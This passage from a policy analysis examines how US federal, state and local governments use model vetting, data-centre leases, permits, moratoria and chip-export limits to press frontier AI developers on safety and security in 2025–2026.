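OpenAI accepted the restrictions within two weeks of the Anthropic order, which also suggests a link, but much of the process had started earlier. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that in April both companies were already working with agencies to decide who would get their new cyber models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by early May the White House had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for vetting models. A source told Axios that OpenAI's talks about GPT-5.6 also began before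 Anthropic shut off its models, and that officials stepped in because the new model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

That explanation is plausible, but officials didn't apply it consistently. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that on 22 June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cybersecurity model that rivalled Mythos at hacking, and met far less political resistance than Anthropic had. One possible reason is that OpenAI had offered an earlier cyber model only to vetted users, whereas it planned to give GPT-5.6 to everyone.

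The inequality used earlier for a developer's choice shows how the Anthropic order could have influenced OpenAI even if no official mentioned it. Suppose that the main cost of agreeing was a 13-day delay, that refusing risked a 90-day ban, and that each day of either cost the same amount, v. Leaving aside court relief and later ill will, OpenAI should agree when

13v < p × 90v, or p > 13/90 ≈ 14 percent

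where p is the chance of a ban if it refused. Before 12 June OpenAI had little reason to think the chance was that high, because Commerce had never done such a thing. Two weeks later, 14 percent would have looked low. The result depends heavily on the expected length of the ban, though. If OpenAI had known that Anthropic's would last only 18 days, the chance would have had to exceed 72 percent. When OpenAI agreed to the preview, Anthropic's public model was still offline and nobody outside the talks could be sure when it would return.

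OpenAI also had reasons to cooperate besides fear. A model that helped criminals break into a hospital would badly damage the company's reputation, and a government test might catch a problem that its own staff had missed. These reasons are consistent with Heath's worry that large developers may welcome such arrangements. A source told Axios that the voluntary framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Altman said he thought government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

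The Anthropic order therefore probably made OpenAI accept stricter terms than it otherwise would have. The order did not cause the review scheme, which Trump had already created. It is also a poor explanation for the September accord, which came three months after the order and followed new safety failures that gave the companies their own reasons to promise better controls.

### Whether de facto licensing exists

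Several observers think the United States now has de facto licensing, in which developers need the government's agreement to release a model even though no statute requires it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank with close ties to Democrats, argues that a combination of steps created this system. He says officials have decided what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that the Anthropic order is an implicit threat to anyone who resists. He also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

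Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the arrangement a "backdoor licensing regime", and Ball calls it "informal" licensing without consistent rules. Ball says it began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. If he is right, Commerce's export order in June strengthened an existing practice rather than creating one.

The two cases from that summer support the claim. By Sacks's account, Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5, and Commerce then issued an order that took it offline. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 and released it once officials were satisfied. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* reports, citing an unnamed source, that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. That would be hard to reconcile with the White House's statement that no permission is required.

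Two cases are a small sample, and both involve closed models with unusually strong hacking abilities. Open models appear to be exempt, and GPT-5.5-Cyber was released without a public dispute. It is fair to say that in June and July 2026 a developer with a model like Mythos needed the government's agreement for a broad release. It is harder to judge whether this continued after August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in October, lists among the unresolved questions which models the framework covers and who has access to it. An outsider who sees a new model come out on time can't tell whether officials approved it, declined to review it or never heard about it.

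## Faster federal data-centre approvals in return for security commitments

Federal officials can also influence a developer by offering benefits such as public land, help with electricity or a quicker permit in return for a promise. The developer accepts a duty it wouldn't otherwise take on because the reward outweighs the burden.

Faster approval is a valuable reward because AI chips are expensive. In early 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that building a data centre costs about $45,000 for each Nvidia H100 in it. Over a chip's typical four-year life, that is $11,250 a year, compared with about $552 a year for the electricity to run it. A developer therefore saves little from cheaper power but loses a great deal when its chips sit idle waiting for power.

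### Special Compute Zones

IFP proposed that the government create "Special Compute Zones", where it would help companies quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. A cluster is a group of computers that can work together on one training run. Five gigawatts was about 50 times the size of the largest clusters at the time. The zones could go on federal land, where local governments have limited control, or near nuclear plants and coal plants due to close.

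Many of the powers that IFP wants to use come from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry for national defence. The government would:

- move data-centre orders for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear ahead of the manufacturers' other orders;
- lend money for new kinds of power plant, such as small nuclear reactors and advanced geothermal plants;
- exempt low-impact steps, such as design work and buying materials, from full environmental review, so that loan money could arrive earlier;
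- use the emergency and national-security exemptions in environmental and endangered-species law.

Using the lending power would be the boldest legal step. The government can use it "without regard to the limitations of existing law", which IFP thinks might let agencies waive environmental review and even override local zoning. IFP concedes that projects under the act have so far gone through environmental review, and that federal regulations require it. A county that lost control of its zoning this way would very likely sue.

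In return, the companies that build, operate and use the data centres would have to protect them against the most capable attackers, mainly hackers working for foreign governments. They would have to secure their networks, hardware and supply chains, and screen their staff. IFP suggests starting from existing standards, such as the Pentagon's strictest cybersecurity certification for contractors, but considers them incomplete. It also wants the intelligence agencies to help by vetting employees, tracking equipment shipments and staging attacks to find weaknesses. Like the security terms in chip licences, these commitments cover theft and sabotage but don't govern what a model does for its customers.

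The federal government has made similar bargains before. IFP points to the CHIPS and Science Act, under which chip makers that take federal money must limit their expansion in China and show how they will protect sensitive research. The Commerce Department can take the money back if a company breaks the terms.

### Why a developer might skip strong security

IFP argues that the market provides too little security, for two reasons. A stolen model could harm the whole country, but its developer mainly considers its own losses. Developers are also racing each other, so one that pays for strong security risks falling behind if its rivals don't.

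Suppose the government offers to get a site running T days sooner, and each day is worth v to the developer, as in the earlier formula. The developer accepts the security commitment when

dL + vT > S + K

- d is how much the security lowers the chance of theft.
- L is the developer's own loss if someone steals the model.
- S is what the security costs.
- K is the business the developer loses to rivals that skip it.

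Suppose strong security costs $3 billion, cuts the chance of theft by 10 percentage points, and loses the developer $2 billion of business to faster rivals. A theft would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $40 billion. The security is worthwhile for the country, because it prevents an expected $5 billion of harm for $3 billion. But the developer would refuse it without a reward worth more than $4 billion, since it would bear $5 billion in costs to prevent an expected loss of $1 billion. At the earlier illustrative rate of $10 million a day for each gigawatt, a 5-gigawatt cluster is worth $50 million a day, so opening it just over 80 days early would be enough. If all its rivals accepted the same terms, the lost business, K, would fall to zero and just over 40 days would be enough.

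The numbers are invented, but they show why a modest saving of time could offset the cost of a lot of security. The result depends heavily on K, for which IFP offers little evidence. IFP cites a 2024 report by the think tank RAND, which found that protecting models from sophisticated attackers would take far more investment than developers were on course to make. That is good evidence that security was too weak, but it doesn't establish that the race was the reason. IFP itself says that private companies lack the expertise to stop the best attackers. If expertise is the main obstacle, help from the National Security Agency would do more than a faster permit.

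A law requiring strong security from every frontier developer would also remove K, at least among American rivals, without giving anyone land or faster approvals. So IFP's argument is a good one for government action, but a weaker one for rewarding companies for complying. A bargain does have a practical advantage, because a president can offer much of it without waiting for Congress.

A second difficulty is that a finished model doesn't stay where the developer trained it. IFP expects developers to train models wherever there is enough power and run them in data centres closer to customers. A thief could then copy the weights from a less secure site instead of the heavily guarded training cluster. A security commitment is much more useful if it covers the weights wherever the developer keeps them.

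### What Order 14141 required

President Biden had already tried a version of this bargain in an order he signed on 14 January 2025. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), required the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites on their land for frontier data centres, hold a competition and lease the sites to the winners. The companies were to aim to start building by the beginning of 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027, and agencies were to speed up the federal permits.

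The two departments had to write several duties into the leases, as far as their legal powers and national security allowed. One of these required companies to follow government standards for protecting everything developed, used or stored at the site, including model weights. Read literally, this covers weights trained at the site even after a copy has left it, which would answer part of the objection about weaker sites.

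The order also required the owner or operator of a data centre to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that later became CAISI. The agreement was to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models developed or run at the site, to assess national-security and other significant risks. This goes beyond any published condition on a chip licence, but it was still a mild requirement because the order specified no test and no result that would stop a release.

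The order also allowed a data centre's owner or operator to be a different company from the AI developer using the site. As with chip licences, the security commitments would have bound a developer that rented space only through its contract with the owner or operator.

The order required companies to obtain enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour, so a solar farm's surplus at noon could not offset gas burned at midnight. IFP thought this unrealistic because gas turbines would have to supply much of the power in the near term. It also complained that the order lacked a full plan for faster permits and that its security requirements were too weak.

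### What Order 14318 removed

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14318, printed in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). His order offers faster environmental reviews, financial support and federal land to "qualifying projects". A project can qualify in any one of four ways:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending;
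- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand;
- it protects national security;
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

The order defines a data-centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so every such project also passes the second test. The $500 million test matters only for supporting projects, such as power plants and chip factories.

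| Subject | Order 14141 (January 2025) | Order 14318 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Government standards, covering model weights | No duty on developers; military leases subject to the base's own security needs |
| Model evaluation | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None |
| Government use of models | Access for national security, on terms at least as good as market rates | None |
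| Investors | Companies report them and exclude any the government objects to | None |
| Electricity | New clean power, matched hourly | No clean-power duty; support extends to gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |
| Chips | A share made in the United States, or a plan to qualify such chips | None |
| Smaller companies | Plans to offer spare computing power to start-ups | None |
| Costs | Companies pay for reviews, grid work and the market value of the land | No such term; loans, grants and tax incentives possible |

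Trump's order addressed two of IFP's complaints by doing more to speed up permits and by allowing gas. IFP had also asked for stronger security requirements, but the order dropped the existing ones, so developers could still get faster approvals and no longer had to promise anything about their models.

Agencies can still ask for security commitments. The military still awards leases competitively, and the Energy and Interior departments must consult Commerce about which companies get access to their sites. Commerce also runs CAISI, so it could easily suggest a testing agreement as a lease term, though the order doesn't direct it to.

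### Who got the federal sites

The Energy Department had identified 16 possible sites in April 2025. Fierce Network's *DOE greenlights $100B plan to turn Superfund site into data center* reports that seven are Superfund sites, which the government lists because of serious contamination. Slides published by the National Academies show that the department named four sites to go ahead on 24 July, the day after Trump revoked the Biden order. Leases there did not have to include the Biden order's terms on weights and evaluation.

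The U.S. Department of Energy judged proposals for its site at Paducah, Kentucky, on technological readiness, finances and plans for getting permits, according to ANS's *DOE seeks proposals for AI data centers at Paducah*. In July 2026 it chose Brookfield to develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt data-centre campus, and NextEra to build 2 gigawatts of gas power and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The department expects construction to finish in 2031. Its announcement covers jobs, power and investment, but doesn't mention any conditions on AI models.

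That same month the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at its Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The lease would be for a 1-gigawatt data centre and about 2 gigawatts of power, first from gas and later from nuclear. NNSA (2026) said any agreement would be subject to "safety and security evaluations". At a nuclear weapons site, those evaluations probably cover the land and buildings rather than AI models.

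The department also invited offers for about 44,000 acres at Idaho National Laboratory, and said in *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* that it would favour projects with new kinds of energy generation and storage. It received proposals for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but turned them down for now, Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. A spokesman said in August 2026 that the department would concentrate on completing and signing leases at Paducah and Portsmouth, Ohio.

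Portsmouth wasn't one of the four sites, but it has the clearest link to a frontier developer. OpenAI's lease with SB Energy there covers about 8 of the campus's 10 gigawatts (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). OpenAI has promised $40 million for the community and yearly public reports on matters such as local hiring, water and energy. Pike County (2026) has published draft terms under which SB Energy and its partners would pay $1.5 billion in place of property tax on up to 17 buildings. These promises address the local effects of any large building and aren't specific to AI.

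The military has also begun to offer land. In November 2026 the Army opened nine bases to data-centre developers, which will have to generate their own electricity. They must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*. This is a costly security commitment, but it protects the base's power supply rather than the AI models.

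A signed lease could contain terms on model weights or testing that don't appear in a press release. If so, the government has little reason to hide them, since publishing the security requirements would let every later bidder plan for them.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The Trump administration does set conditions when it cares about the result. Under its Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, companies that build data centres are supposed to supply or pay for their own power so that other customers' bills don't rise. The department has applied the pledge to the federal sites. NNSA cites it as the reason for pairing the Savannah River data centre with its own power plant. At Paducah, the planned generation and storage would exceed the campus's needs, and the surplus would go to the regional grid.

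OpenAI has made a similar promise for the Ohio campus. It says SB Energy will pay for all the grid upgrades and new transmission lines that the data centres need, and that other customers will pay none of the cost.

Biden's order had also required companies to pay for new power and grid work, so this part of his bargain has in effect returned, probably for political reasons. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) summarises a news report that officials are using federal land partly to overcome local opposition. Higher electricity bills are one of the opponents' main complaints, so a promise about bills helps to get data centres built, while a promise to let CAISI test a model would not reduce local opposition.

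The pledge is also easier to check than a safety term, since a utility can measure how much power a plant produces and find out who paid for a line. But Biden's order addressed the problem of choosing a safety standard by telling Commerce to pick the security standards and leaving the evaluations to a specialist institute.

### What limits the reward

Faster approvals can persuade developers to make security commitments only if developers that refuse have to wait longer. Executive Order 14318 offers faster reviews to any AI data centre above 100 megawatts, regardless of its security. A later administration that wanted security commitments in return would first have to end this unconditional offer, and developers would see that as a penalty.

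Federal land is still scarce enough for the government to offer in exchange for security commitments, but most developers don't need it. They can build on private land, as SB Energy seems set to do beside the Portsmouth site. An energy project on public land also automatically triggers federal environmental review, as IFP notes, so the government would have to save the developer more time elsewhere than the review adds.

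Federal permits often aren't what delays a project, either. IFP considers steady power supply the greatest bottleneck. It reported in 2025 that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had sold out beyond 2030, and that a new transmission line took ten years on average. More than 70 percent of energy projects seeking a grid connection eventually withdraw because of long waits, according to rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version of the proposal. State regulators still have a role when a project is on federal land. Kentucky's utility commission, for example, must approve the power agreement for Paducah.

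In the formula, a quick wetlands permit makes T zero if the turbines arrive two years later. Moving a developer to the front of the turbine queue would be a far stronger reward, and the developer might accept demanding terms in return. But it would delay deliveries to whoever had already ordered those turbines, perhaps a utility that needs them to prevent blackouts.

Some federal money for power goes to utilities, which can't promise anything about the security of model weights. In February 2026 the Energy Department closed a $26.5 billion loan package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power, according to its *Powering America's AI Future*. The loans will add more than 16 gigawatts to the grid, and data centres may well use some of it.

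The government also loses leverage once the developer has received faster approval. Before signing a lease, the government can choose another bidder. Once the data centre is running, the government can't take back the months it saved the owner. It could threaten to end the lease, but few people would believe it would shut down a multi-gigawatt site over a late security audit. Smaller penalties, such as higher rent or repayment of a loan, are more believable.

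Building in phases gives the government more than one chance to enforce security commitments. Construction at the Ohio campus is due to continue until 2032, NNSA plans a phased lease at Savannah River, and the Paducah plan had three phases. The Energy Department could withhold the land for each new phase until the company passed a security check on the previous one. It would have to write this condition into the original lease, because a company that has already spent billions on the first phase would reasonably object to new terms for the second.

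## State and local permits, moratoria and the bill tying construction to AI safety law

A company that builds a data centre on private land can avoid a federal lease, but it still needs permission from state and local governments. They can refuse a site, approve it with conditions, or stop issuing permits for a while. So far they have used these powers mainly to deal with electricity, water, noise and pollution. A bill in Congress would halt construction nationwide until new laws require the government to approve AI products before release.

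### How a conditional use permit works

A zoning code lists what owners may build in each part of a town or county. Some uses need no special permission, while others need a conditional use permit because they suit some sites but would be a nuisance elsewhere. A county might require this permit for data centres on farmland or near houses.

Procedures vary, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. The landowner or builder files an application with a site plan, often with studies of noise, traffic, water and power.
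2. Planning staff compare the plans with the local code and recommend approval, refusal or conditions.
3. The local government notifies the neighbours and holds a public hearing, usually before a planning commission or zoning board.
4. The board or the elected council decides whether the project meets the code's standards, which can be as loose as compatibility with the surrounding area. It can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions.
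5. The applicant or an opponent can usually challenge the decision in court.

Permit conditions normally stay with the land, so a new owner must follow them too. If an inspector finds a breach, the local government can order the owner to fix it, impose fines and, as a last resort, revoke the permit. But as with federal leases, officials are unlikely to close a working site, so a condition works best if the builder has to meet it before opening. For example, a county can refuse to let anyone use the building until the required sound wall is up.

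Localities tend to ask for the same kinds of things:

- **Power:** the builder pays for new lines and substations, and runs backup generators only in emergencies and for short tests.
- **Water:** the site stays under a usage limit, uses recycled water, or installs a cooling system that needs less.
- **Noise:** the site meets a decibel limit at the property line and keeps a minimum distance from houses.
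- **Disclosure:** the builder publishes the expected use of power and water, and sometimes names the company that will use the building.
- **Taxes and payments:** the owner makes a fixed payment in place of property tax, or contributes to schools and roads. This is often a separate agreement that the two sides negotiate alongside the permit.

New York has begun to standardise such demands. In July 2026 its governor told the state's development agency to publish a "Community Investment Framework", covering local hiring, wages, infrastructure and a fund for services such as childcare and schools. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) advises builders to expect local governments to use it as a starting point in negotiations.

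No publicly known data-centre permit has contained a term about model safety. Thousands of local governments issue permits, so an exception is possible. But it is unlikely, because zoning staff can't judge a model test, the applicant is often a landlord rather than the AI developer, and a court would want a link between the condition and the purpose of the permit.

Local politics also discourages counties from using permits to require model testing. Suppose a builder would give up at most $50 million to get its permit. If the county uses $10 million of that for model testing, only $40 million is left for local needs such as schools and sound walls. Residents would bear the whole cost, while the whole country would benefit from a safer model.

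A state that tied data-centre permits to AI safety might also prompt a federal response. The Regulatory Review reports that a December 2025 Trump administration order exempted data-centre laws from its plan for a federal law overriding state AI laws. The order also tells agencies to identify money they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", but includes no similar exemption there. Unlike a condition on noise, a permit condition on model testing could easily count as an AI law.

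### New York's pause

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, making New York the first state to pause permits for large data centres. The legislature had passed its own version, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. The bill, which Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes in detail, differs from the order in several ways.

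| Subject | Executive Order 62 | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size of data centre | 50 megawatts or more | 20 megawatts or more |
| Permits on hold | Discretionary permits from the state's environment department | All new approvals from that department |
| Projects that can continue | Those with applications the department judged complete before 14 July; sites mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care | Those already under construction when the bill takes effect |
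| Length | Until the state finishes an impact study | One year |
| Deadline for the study | None | 18 months |

Many air, water and wetlands permits are discretionary. The order doesn't affect ministerial permits, which officials must issue to anyone who meets fixed requirements, or any local permits. A large data centre that needs only these permits can still go ahead, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) points out. Davis Polk suggests that some builders consider shrinking their projects below 50 megawatts.

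The order sets no fixed deadline for ending the pause, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), and the period of up to a year given in news reports is Hochul's estimate. The pause ends when the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, completes a generic environmental impact statement, a study of data centres across the state rather than at one site. The study must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, and the public can comment. In a related proceeding on grid connections, the department must hold a technical conference by 31 December 2026 and publish a white paper by 12 February 2027.

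The legislature's bill has a fixed end date, but the state could start issuing permits again six months before its study is due. The bill would also impose permanent duties. Before a large data centre got a permit, the applicant would have to hold a public hearing in the community and explain its expected use of power and water and the subsidies it wanted. Data centres with a peak load of 5 megawatts or more would have to buy 90 percent of their electricity from renewable sources by 2040.

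Hochul's office called the bill complex and said it needed more work. Hodgson Russ predicts in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* that she will veto it by the end of the year. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that the bill had still not reached her desk on 2 December, when supporters rallied to press for her signature. The state's Business Council opposes the bill's "expansive and unworkable mandates". The head of a pipefitters' association objected only to the freeze, because his members want the construction work, according to Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*.

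Neither the order nor the bill is known to set conditions on how developers test or release models. Hochul had dealt with that separately in March, when she signed the final version of the RAISE Act. From 1 January 2027, the Act requires frontier developers to publish how they manage risks and to report safety incidents (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*, 2026). She could have tried to link data-centre construction to the Act, for instance by letting data centres go ahead if their main users met its standards early.

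Keeping construction permits separate from AI safety law was probably the better choice. A safety statute can apply to a developer that trains its models in Texas, while a permit condition affects only those who want to build in New York, and few of the largest data centres are there. That may be changing. The state's grid operator has requests from data centres for nearly 12 gigawatts, more than six times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and more than 8 gigawatts of those requests arrived in 2025. Many of these projects may never be built, but New York could refuse permits for much more capacity than its present data centres suggest.

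### Maine's veto and pauses elsewhere

Maine's legislature passed a similar moratorium earlier in 2026, before New York acted, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have stopped a data centre that would bring jobs to a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Mills said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted that project, which already had approval.

*New York, a state without nearly any data centers* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that at least a dozen states have considered moratoria but made little progress. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) lists a Texas moratorium of 3 August, pending a state audit, among the proposals in other states. Local governments have been more willing to act. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities that had imposed a moratorium. The Regulatory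 Review cites an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed $156 billion of data-centre projects in 2025.

Those delays are expensive, but they give no single government much influence over a developer's safety practices. Thirty-eight states offer data centres tax incentives, so a developer that dislikes New York's terms can build in another state that offers them. To prevent this, many states would have to ask for the same safety measures at once, and so far they disagree even about whether they want data centres.

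### xAI's gas turbines

OpenAI's landlord applies for the permits at its Ohio campus. xAI, the frontier developer founded by Elon Musk, has applied for air permits for its data centres around Memphis, either itself or through an affiliate. It needed the permits because it powers the sites with its own gas turbines. It has twice started running turbines before it had a permit.

The first dispute was over xAI's data centre in South Memphis, Tennessee, which opened in June 2024. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents, says in *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) that xAI installed 35 turbines there without permits. On 2 July 2025 the county health department approved 15 permanent turbines. The Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, reported that these would have equipment to remove much of the nitrogen oxide from their exhaust. The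 NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and another group appealed, but a county board upheld the permit in December by six votes to one.

By then xAI was also using turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre, Colossus 2, just across the state line. Mississippi's environmental regulator reasoned that federal requirements didn't apply to "temporary" turbines, then defined as those running for less than a year. According to DeSoto County News, a lawyer for the opponents replied that turbines need air permits whatever they are called. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later ruled that such turbines do need permits. Earthjustice, an environmental law group involved in the case, says drone footage showed the Southaven turbines still running without permits nearly two weeks later.

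In March 2026 the state approved 41 turbines at Southaven, totalling 1.2 gigawatts. About 20 were already running, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. Opponents appealed against the permit in April. In a separate federal lawsuit, the NAACP argues that xAI ran 27 turbines illegally and so avoided a review that would have required the best available pollution controls.

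On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the lawsuit. She held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), but she has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. She let the Justice Department, which had tried to stop the case, take part but rejected its claim that it could end the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). xAI has told a federal appeals court that the military relies on Grok, its AI model, for targeting.

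A developer might not wait for a permit because running turbines early can be worth a lot of money. If the 41 turbines are all about the same size, 20 of them supply nearly 0.6 gigawatts. At the earlier illustrative value of $10 million a day for each gigawatt, running those 20 early is worth about $180 million a month. Waiting would be cheaper only if a fine were both very large and quite likely. The regulators could have changed that calculation by ordering xAI to turn the turbines off, but in Mississippi they decided that xAI didn't need a permit yet.

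The dispute suggests that air permits are a weak tool for improving AI safety. Regulators were slow to make xAI wait even for air pollution controls, which are the purpose of the permits. They would have had much more trouble making it wait for a test of Grok, because such a test has no obvious connection to a turbine. If xAI loses the lawsuit, other developers may become more reluctant to start without a permit, which would give officials more leverage.

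The lawsuit also depends on the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue over breaches of air-pollution requirements. This allowed the NAACP to go to court even though the Justice Department wanted the case to end. If a state wrote a model-safety testing requirement into an air permit, citizens probably couldn't use the same provision to enforce it, because the requirement would have nothing to do with emissions. Enforcement would then depend on officials who might prefer to let the company carry on.

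The Ratepayer Protection Pledge will probably lead more developers to burn gas on site. A company that does this depends less on its utility and more on whoever issues the air permit.

### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, the most direct attempt so far to use limits on both data-centre construction and chip exports to get AI safety rules. Sanders leads the Senate version. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Neither chamber has passed the bill.

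The Senate version, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, has four sections. The first gives the title, and the second collects warnings about AI from scientists and business leaders, including the heads of several frontier developers. The other two contain the halt on construction and the export ban.

Under Section 3, a site counts as an AI data centre if anyone, whether owner or tenant, uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or has liquid cooling. Connected sites under common control count as one, so a company can't avoid the halt by dividing a campus into smaller sites.

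Once the bill became law, nobody could begin or continue building or upgrading such a site until Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to make sure they are safe and effective and don't threaten people's health, rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, and policies are in place to prevent AI from displacing them;
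- new data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no government subsidies and create union jobs, and the communities they affect can reject them.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. Otherwise, developers could argue that a partial safety law had met the conditions and start building again.

The first item would replace the informal licensing system that seemed to operate in mid-2026 with a statutory one. "Safe and effective" is also the test that American law applies to new medicines. But developers would need approval only before release, so they could still train a dangerous model and use it internally unless Congress wrote a broader law than the bill requires.

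The rest of section 3 requires the Energy Secretary to publish quarterly reports on each data centre's water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and finances. The reports don't have to cover which models a site trains or runs. The secretary could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine for building during the halt. Since the Energy Department doesn't issue most data-centre permits, it isn't clear how well this enforcement would work.

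Section 4 would require the Commerce Secretary to prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for other large-scale AI training and use, to any country without laws comparable to those in section 3. The ban would begin the day the bill became law, when the United States would not have such laws itself. It is hard to think of a country that would qualify, since it would need rules on product approval, workers' share of the gains and local consent to data centres. In practice, the United States would stop exporting AI chips to almost every country, including Britain and Japan.

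The bill doesn't define how similar a foreign law must be to count as comparable. If product approval were the only test, China might come closer to qualifying than most American allies, because its regulators already review AI models before public release. The bill also sets no end date for the export ban, which would continue after Congress lifted the halt on construction at home.

### Whether the halt would work

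Unlike all the earlier examples of leverage, this bill would give a company nothing it could do to get its approval. If Anthropic arranged excellent outside tests and OpenAI arranged none, the halt would treat their new data centres the same, and only Congress could lift it. The pressure would therefore fall on Congress, mostly from companies that wanted to start building again.

To end the moratorium, those companies could support a safety law or lobby for repeal, which would burden them less. No Congress can bind a later one, so legislators could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the bill's conditions. In the Senate, both repeal and a safety law would normally need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate.

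A Congress with enough votes for the moratorium might still not be able to pass the safety law, because legislators can often agree to stop something before they agree on what should replace it. Developers can currently keep building if Congress does nothing, whereas the bill would keep construction frozen until Congress acted. That would give the industry a strong reason to help write rules it could accept. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the aim as giving "democracy a chance to catch up".

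The halt would hurt companies with half-finished sites first, because it covers work already under way. Construction would stop on the Ohio campus that OpenAI plans to use, leaving SB Energy with the bills and the builders without work. Nvidia would lose customers at home and abroad. Developers that already had a lot of computing power would keep it, while new competitors would have to rent from a fixed supply at rising prices. A halt meant to restrain the largest AI companies could therefore protect their lead over domestic competitors.

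The construction halt would still constrain those companies. OpenAI's electricity use grew more than ninefold in the two years to the end of 2025, which it couldn't have done using only existing buildings. Anyone who thinks that models become more dangerous mainly as developers use more computing power has a reason to want the halt, even if Congress never passes the laws that are supposed to end it.

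Existing data centres could go on training and running models, but the bill would forbid "upgrading" them and doesn't define the term. If the owner of a 1-gigawatt site replaced its chips with new ones that do twice as much work for the same electricity, the site's computing power would double without any new building. The bill's definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, so a court might well treat the replacement as an upgrade and forbid it. But the same reading could stop an owner from installing quieter fans or cleaner turbines, because the bill makes no exception for improvements that help the neighbours. The sponsors could fix this by banning any increase in a site's computing power and allowing other work.

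Developers could also keep releasing models without federal approval throughout the halt. A company that finished a risky model the week before the bill passed could sell it the week after. The halt would slow the growth of computing power, but it wouldn't require developers to test models they train in existing data centres.

A halt at home would normally push construction abroad, to places such as Abu Dhabi or Malaysia, and the bill's sponsors included the export ban to prevent this. The ban should work well for new sites that need American chips, which would include most of the sites an American developer would want. It is weaker for computing power that is already abroad, because the bill restricts shipments of hardware but not the rental of computers over the internet. American developers could therefore outbid local customers for space in existing foreign data centres.

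President Trump has argued that state regulation of AI gives up ground to China, and opponents of a national halt would surely make the same argument. Sanders's office replies that the export ban would stop a global race to build dangerous AI. The bill's findings also quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to a pause or a slowdown, but both made this conditional on other countries slowing down too.

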